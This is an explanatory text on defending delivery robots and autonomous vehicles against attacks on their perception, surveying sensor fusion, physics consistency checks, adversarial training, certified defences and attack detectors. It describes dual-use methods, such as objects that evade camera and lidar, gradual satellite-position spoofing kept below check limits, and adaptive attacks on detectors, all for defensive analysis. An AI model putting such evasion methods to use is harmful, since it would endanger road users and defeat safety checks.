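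The delivery robot's weakest input of this kind is the customer's doorway photograph, because it arrives as a file. The robot could instead photograph the door on its first visit, once the customer has confirmed that the parcel arrived. A thief would then have to alter a real doorway, and could no longer submit a file crafted for an image-scaling attack. The company would have to make that first delivery without the doorway check.

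The company can authenticate inputs that have a sender. The sender uses a secret key to compute a signature from the message, and the receiver checks that the two match. Someone who alters the message can't produce a matching signature without the key. This works for the map, delivery orders, traffic-signal messages and software updates. Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, use a related check inside a small research vehicle. Its computer periodically calculates a short fingerprint, or *hash*, of the perception software to detect whether someone has changed a file such as the model's weights.

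Nobody can sign the light from a scene, because a signature requires someone to apply a key to a message, and an object such as a van only reflects daylight. A good picture of the van can also send nearly the same light into the lens. The camera could sign each image, but that would reveal only tampering between the camera and the model. A lidar is a partial exception because it can mark its own pulses, although a mirror also returns the marked pulses.

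A council could print a digitally signed code on its closure notices. The signed message would have to include the place and the dates, or a prankster could photograph the code and put up a copy in another street. The robot could then trust a notice it sees, but it could not assume that a street without one is open, since anybody can tear a notice down. The codes would also not help the robot detect vans and pedestrians, which don't carry them.

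### When two sensors help

*Sensor fusion* combines data from several sensors into one description, which helps against an attack that affects only one of them. An image of a pedestrian projected onto the road has no height, so the lidar should measure flat tarmac. A laser fired into the lidar to hide a van doesn't remove the van from the camera image.

The benefit depends on what the software does when the sensors disagree. Suppose an attacker can make the camera miss a real van with probability $p_c$ and the lidar miss it with probability $p_l$, independently, and can create a false van in each with the same probabilities. If the software accepts a van that either sensor reports, then

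$$P(\text{hiding}) = p_c\,p_l, \qquad P(\text{appearing}) = 1 - (1-p_c)(1-p_l).$$

With both probabilities at 0.5, hiding a van works 25 percent of the time and making a false one appear works 75 percent of the time. If the software accepts a van only when both sensors report it, the two figures swap. Before crossing a road, the robot should therefore accept a van when either sensor reports it, because a missed van could kill someone, even though this rule makes the prankster's task easier. For *unlock*, it should require every sensor to agree that the doorway is right.

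Extra sensors of the same kind help much less. Tsai and colleagues point out that duplicates protect against random faults but not against an attacker who knows how that kind of sensor works. A second lidar of the same model would probably miss the van for the same reason as the first.

### One object that evaded two sensors

The multiplication above assumes that the attacker must get lucky separately with each sensor. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that avoids this by using a single 3D-printed object against both sensors. Changing an object's shape affects both the camera image and the lidar points, whereas stickers change its colour but not the distances a lidar measures. The researchers started with a computer model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and had software adjust its surface until simulated versions of both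 sensors failed to detect it. The resulting cone looked slightly worn or broken.

One attack on sensor fusion used three types of altered object, each tested in 100 recorded driving scenes against the fusion software in Apollo and Autoware.AI. It succeeded more than 91 percent of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of the software, and about 75 percent of the time when an object designed for one fusion program was used against another. In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

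The physical evidence was narrower. A real car's lidar failed to detect the printed object in 107 of 108 frames, but the researchers tested the camera and lidar together only on a miniature scene, where the object evaded both at 85 to 90 percent of positions. The object also hides only itself, so an attacker could use it to make a car crash into a cone, but not to hide an approaching van from the delivery robot.

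Later attackers found that deceiving one sensor was sometimes enough. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) describes an attack that defeats fusion models through the camera alone, even though designers often treat the camera as the less important sensor. A patch attached to a vehicle can make the combined system miss that vehicle. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, reports a study in which false lidar signals alone compromised all eight widely used detectors tested, including some that also used cameras. Another group used a single object to attack camera, lidar and radar together.

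In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer detectors on simulated lidar attacks in recorded drives. One of them, LoGoNet, also used camera images, which the simulation left unaltered. The attacks still hid a car from it in 68 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the settings. The range was 71 to 100 percent for the lidar-only detectors that, like LoGoNet, worked from a single frame. Phantom cars deceived LoGoNet in 11 to 37 percent of cases and these lidar-only detectors in 7 to 37 percent.

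An uncompromised camera therefore did little to help LoGoNet. If one sensor is right, some rule could in principle pick it out, but training on data in which the sensors always agree is unlikely to teach a network that rule. But this is only one fusion detector, and software that compares two separate lists of objects might do better.

An attacker can also coordinate two false signals. In *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026), matching false evidence in camera and lidar data from 400 recorded scenes deceived a perception model 85.5 percent of the time. The study inserted the evidence into the recordings instead of transmitting it to real sensors. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) simulates the same kind of attack and lists effects that its simulation leaves out: filters in car cameras block most infrared light, a beam weakens over distance, and a strong beam can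 saturate the camera. These experiments show what happens if both false signals reach the perception model, but not that anyone can deliver them to a moving car.

Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found that only seven attacked systems with sensor fusion. Researchers who defeated a single sensor often recommended fusion as the remedy without testing it. A designer who buys a second sensor for security should ask for a test that attacks only one sensor, since that is the case fusion is supposed to handle.

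### Checks against physics and the recent past

Software can detect some false descriptions of a scene because they are physically impossible. At ten frames a second, a van travelling at 30 km/h moves 0.83 metres between frames. If its reported position moves 5 metres in that time, the van would have to be going 180 km/h, so the software can reject the reading. It can also check whether a solid object blocks the lidar's view of whatever is behind it, as it should.

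An attacker who knows a check's limit can stay below it. Suppose a robot compares each satellite position, once a second, with its previous position estimate plus the distance its wheels have covered since, and rejects differences of more than 20 centimetres. An attacker who shifts the satellite position by a further 15 centimetres each second passes every check and moves the estimate 9 metres in a minute. To catch this, the software also has to compare the total movement measured by satellite and by the wheels over a longer period. The robot travels about 84 metres in that minute, so a wheel count accurate to 1 percent would be wrong by less than a metre, and a 9-metre difference would stand out.

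In a review of attacks on vehicle sensors, Zhang, Luo and colleagues conclude that consistency checks limit errors best outdoors, where a scene has many features to compare. Other robots within range can provide a further check, for instance by comparing satellite positions, unless the attacker has deceived them too.

Many detectors combine several frames, but they use the older frames mainly to refine what the newest one contains, not to check it. *ATLAS* tested a detector that combines four frames against an attack that hides a car. The attack succeeded about 47 percent of the time when it had affected only the newest frame, about 90 percent when it had affected all four, and about 15 percent when the newest frame was clean again but the other three were still affected.

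Using more frames also helped against removal attacks but made phantoms more effective. With the widest simulated removal attack, the best multi-frame detector missed the target car 50 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for an older single-frame one. But the strongest stationary phantom deceived the multi-frame detector 50 percent of the time and the older one only 32 percent. *ATLAS* attributes this to a common training shortcut, in which developers copy the lidar points of a car from one scene and paste them into another. A detector trained this way learns to accept cars where no laser pulse hit one. On the delivery robot, it would be less likely to miss a hidden van but more likely to be fooled by a prankster's phantom.

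### Adversarial training

In *adversarial training*, developers attack their own model while it is learning. At each step, software finds a harmful change to a training image, and the model then learns to give the right answer for the altered image:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,t)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in A'} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,t\big)\Big]$$

Here $A'$ is the set of changes the developers use in training, and the other symbols are defined as before. The training helps reliably only to the extent that $A'$ resembles the real attacker's action space $A$.

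*Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* measured the effect on two models that read German road signs. The attack cast shadows on the signs and was not part of the training.

| Model | Clean signs, before → after | Shadowed signs, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5-cls | 95% → 74% | 56% → 69% |
| ViT-small | 96% → 68% | 23% → 60% |

Adversarial training lowered YOLOv5-cls's accuracy on clean signs by 21 points and raised it on shadowed signs by 13. Its average accuracy would improve only if more than $21/(21+13)$, or 62 percent, of signs were under attack. For ViT-small the figure is 43 percent. A company might accept a lower average to avoid one disastrous error, but not if the defended model misclassifies a quarter of ordinary signs. Defences that need less computation, such as compressing the image to remove fine patterns, mostly lowered both models' accuracy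 on shadowed signs as well as clean ones.

### What a certificate guarantees

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because a stronger search may find a change to the input that still causes an error. A *certified defence* proves that no change of a stated kind can alter the model's answer for a given image.

One method against patches uses voting. Suppose an image is 224 pixels wide. The software cuts out 224 vertical bands, each 20 pixels wide and each starting one pixel further along (the last ones wrap around to the other edge), and classifies every band separately. A patch $m$ pixels wide can touch at most $K = m + 20 - 1$ bands. At worst it moves all $K$ of those votes from the leading label to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by $2K$. The answer is therefore safe if

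$$n_1 - n_2 > 2K,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the leading label and the runner-up. A patch 30 pixels wide touches at most 49 bands, so a vote of 170 to 40 is safe from it, whatever the patch looks like and however much the attacker knows.

The guarantee holds only up to the stated patch size. As the robot approaches, a poster that covered 30 pixels at 10 metres covers 60 at 5 metres. It can then touch 79 bands, so a lead of 130 votes is no longer enough. The certificate also doesn't cover a second poster, a projector or a laser. Even within its limits, it guarantees only that the answer won't change, and the original answer may be wrong.

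Certified defences for models that combine sensors are not yet ready for the road. *Safety in Embodied AI* lists MMCert, a 2024 certified defence for models that combine several kinds of data, but its tests used videos of human activities (Kinetics-400) and pictures of food (Food-101). In 2026 Tsai and colleagues still judged adversarial training and certified defences to be resource-intensive, limited to specific attacks and therefore less practical for real-time driving.

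### Do vision-language models resist attacks better?

*Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* claims that vision-language models are naturally more robust than conventional models. It compares six vision-language models, fine-tuned on three driving tasks, with conventional models on shadowed signs, deceptive road patches and camouflaged vehicles. It reports that accuracy fell by 33 to 74 percent for the conventional models and by less than 8 percent on average for the vision-language models. The accuracies it lists for vision-language models trained on a single task average out to a drop of nearly 9 points. On traffic signs alone, these models lost between 8.6 and 15.8 points.

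The difference is still large, but the attacks, such as shadows and camouflage patterns, came from earlier work on conventional models and were not designed to deceive vision-language models. The experiment therefore shows that these attacks transfer poorly to vision-language models, which is useful against an attacker who copies a published pattern. It didn't test an attacker who has the model and searches for its weaknesses.

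The faster of the two models with published timings took 80 milliseconds per answer, but it ran on a data-centre processor that a pavement robot couldn't carry. Using a vision-language model also reintroduces the problem of scene-text injection.

### Detecting attacks, and testing the detector

A designer can add a separate monitor instead of changing the model. Evtimov and colleagues found that guards around an unchanged model were easier to keep up to date than a hardened model, because engineers could quickly add a guard when someone discovered a new attack.

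The detector that Sahu and colleagues built for end-to-end driving models does not use the driving model's internals. It compares images from three cameras with overlapping views, and compares each set of images with the previous one, to find changes that don't fit together. It then labels the images as normal or as showing one of the three disturbances from the driving tests: blur, coloured stripes or faint "ghost" patterns. It made no mistakes on 4,450 simulated test samples, 1,780 of them normal, and took 0.16 milliseconds per decision on a workstation graphics processor.

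But the detector had trained on examples of the same three attacks. Methods that learned only what normal images look like did much worse in the same study. They recognised the blur every time but never the ghost patterns, and they labelled almost every normal image as an attack. The perfect score is therefore good evidence that the detector recognises attacks it was trained on, but almost no evidence about how it would handle a fourth kind.

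Even for the known attacks, the test didn't include an *adaptive attack*, one designed with knowledge of the defence. An attacker who knows about a detector can search for an input that both causes the wrong decision and avoids detection. A test with older attacks measures only how well the defence stops attackers who don't know about it. Evtimov and colleagues cite a series of defences that scored well on benchmarks and then failed against attackers who knew how they worked.

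Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed an attacker without this knowledge. They argue that an adaptive attack would be hard because it would need very precise sound or electromagnetic patterns amid background noise. This is plausible for the blur and the stripes but less convincing for the ghost patterns, since an attacker who can already alter the image data can choose exact pixel values.

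A useful adaptive test gives skilled testers the detector's code and parameters, lets them change their method, and judges each attack by its effect on the robot's decision. The testers should report how long they tried, because withstanding a month of expert effort is much harder than withstanding an afternoon of it. Certified defences also need this testing for every kind of change the certificate doesn't cover.

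### Limits on what perception can trigger

The company can also assume that the model will sometimes be wrong and restrict what follows. A wrong *wait* costs a few seconds, while a wrong *unlock* loses the parcel for good, so the two shouldn't need the same evidence. One possible set of limits is:

| Decision | Evidence required | What an attacker gains by causing it |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Any sensor reports a hazard | A short delay |
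| Reroute | A blocked path, and a new route on streets the company has approved | Some choice of route |
| Stop | A serious fault or a suspected attack, with the compartment staying locked | A stationary robot |
| Cross | Every sensor reports a clear road, at a crossing marked on the map | Possibly a collision |
| Unlock | Position, doorway and code all match, and the customer confirms on their own phone | The parcel |

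The phone confirmation is useful because it doesn't pass through anything in the street. It wouldn't stop a thief who has taken over the customer's account. The company should also require it for the remote operator's *unlock* command. Otherwise, telephoning the control room would remain the easiest way in.

A speed limit protects people around the robot when its model fails. With a reaction time of $t_r$ added to the earlier formula for braking distance, the robot needs a distance of

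$$v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 1.4 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 2 m/s², this is about 1.2 metres. A simple ultrasonic sensor with a range of 2 metres could then stop the robot before it hit someone, without any learned model. On a road the danger comes from the van's speed, and moving slowly makes matters worse. A road 6 metres wide takes 4.3 seconds to cross at that speed and 8.6 seconds at half of it.

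### The price of a safe stop

When a monitor detects a possible attack, the usual advice is to switch to something simpler. Sahu and colleagues suggest a safe halt. In Tsai and colleagues' work, the vehicle switches to a *fallback module*, a verified substitute for the part that seems to have failed, and keeps running. They tested this by blinding a depth camera and tampering with the perception software.

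A safety controller can make a vehicle too cautious even when nobody is attacking. Sahu and colleagues tested two driving models, Interfuser and Transfuser, of which only Interfuser has a safety controller that overrules risky actions. With blurred images in every eleventh frame, Interfuser scored 70 out of 100 and Transfuser 36. But with no attack, Interfuser completed only 74 percent of the route before time ran out, because it drove slowly and made unnecessary stops. These figures come from one route, and Interfuser finished the whole route in several of the runs under attack, so chance probably accounts for part of the difference.

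An attacker who wants the robot to stop can easily exploit a safe stop, as with the low-confidence rule in the first section. Without a monitor, the robot might carry on when a prankster disturbs its camera images with a flickering lamp. If a monitor stops the robot whenever the images look suspicious, the prankster only has to make them look suspicious, which is much easier than making the model report a particular false object. Better detection makes this trick more reliable, and the thief in a quiet street could use it too.

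Stopping the robot when an alarm sounds can still be worthwhile, since a stranded robot does far less harm than a collision. But the company should choose where the robot stops. If an alarm sounds halfway across a road, the robot should finish crossing. If it sounds in an empty alley, the robot could continue at reduced speed, using the sensors that still agree, to a busier place where an operator can look around. A blinded robot may have no sensor good enough for this, in which case it will have to stop where it is.

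### Thirty-six false alarms an hour

A monitor also raises alarms by mistake. If it examines $r$ frames a second and wrongly flags a fraction $\varepsilon$ of normal ones, the number of false alarms in an hour is

$$N = 3600\,r\,\varepsilon.$$

A detector that wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of frames, at ten frames a second, raises 36 false alarms an hour. If the robot stopped for 30 seconds each time, it would stand still for 18 minutes of every hour. If an operator instead took two minutes to check each alarm, a fleet of 100 robots would keep 120 operators continuously busy. With one real attack in every 10,000 hours of operation, they would check about 360,000 false alarms for each attack.

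Few published tests are large enough to rule out such a rate. Sahu and colleagues' detector raised no false alarms on 1,780 normal samples, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.17 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At the simulator's 20 frames a second, that would mean about 120 false alarms an hour. An older detector in the same comparison was 98.1 percent accurate overall but wrongly flagged 2.5 percent of normal images, or 1,800 an hour at the same frame rate.

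The company can require several suspicious frames in a row before the robot reacts. If the errors in the 0.1 percent example were independent, requiring two would reduce false alarms from 36 an hour to one in about 28 hours. Real errors cluster, because glare or a dirty lens lasts for more than one frame. Suppose each false alarm has a 50 percent chance of continuing into the next frame. The 36 wrong frames an hour then form about 18 runs, and the robot must see ten suspicious frames in a row to keep false alarms to one in about 28 hours. Ten frames take a second, in which a van at 30 km/h travels more than 8 metres.

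An attacker can also evade a rule that needs ten suspicious frames in a row by disturbing only some frames. Blurring every eleventh frame reduced Transfuser's score from 100 to 36 and would never trigger such a rule. Counting suspicious frames over several seconds would catch this attack, but brief glare could then cause a false alarm.

A response that causes little delay avoids much of this difficulty, because the robot can then react to a single frame. If it responds to an alarm at the kerb by waiting two more seconds and looking again, 36 false alarms delay it by at most 72 seconds an hour. It can call an operator only when an alarm persists. A prankster who sets off one alarm delays the robot by two seconds, and to delay it longer has to stay there with the lamp, in view of the robot's other cameras.
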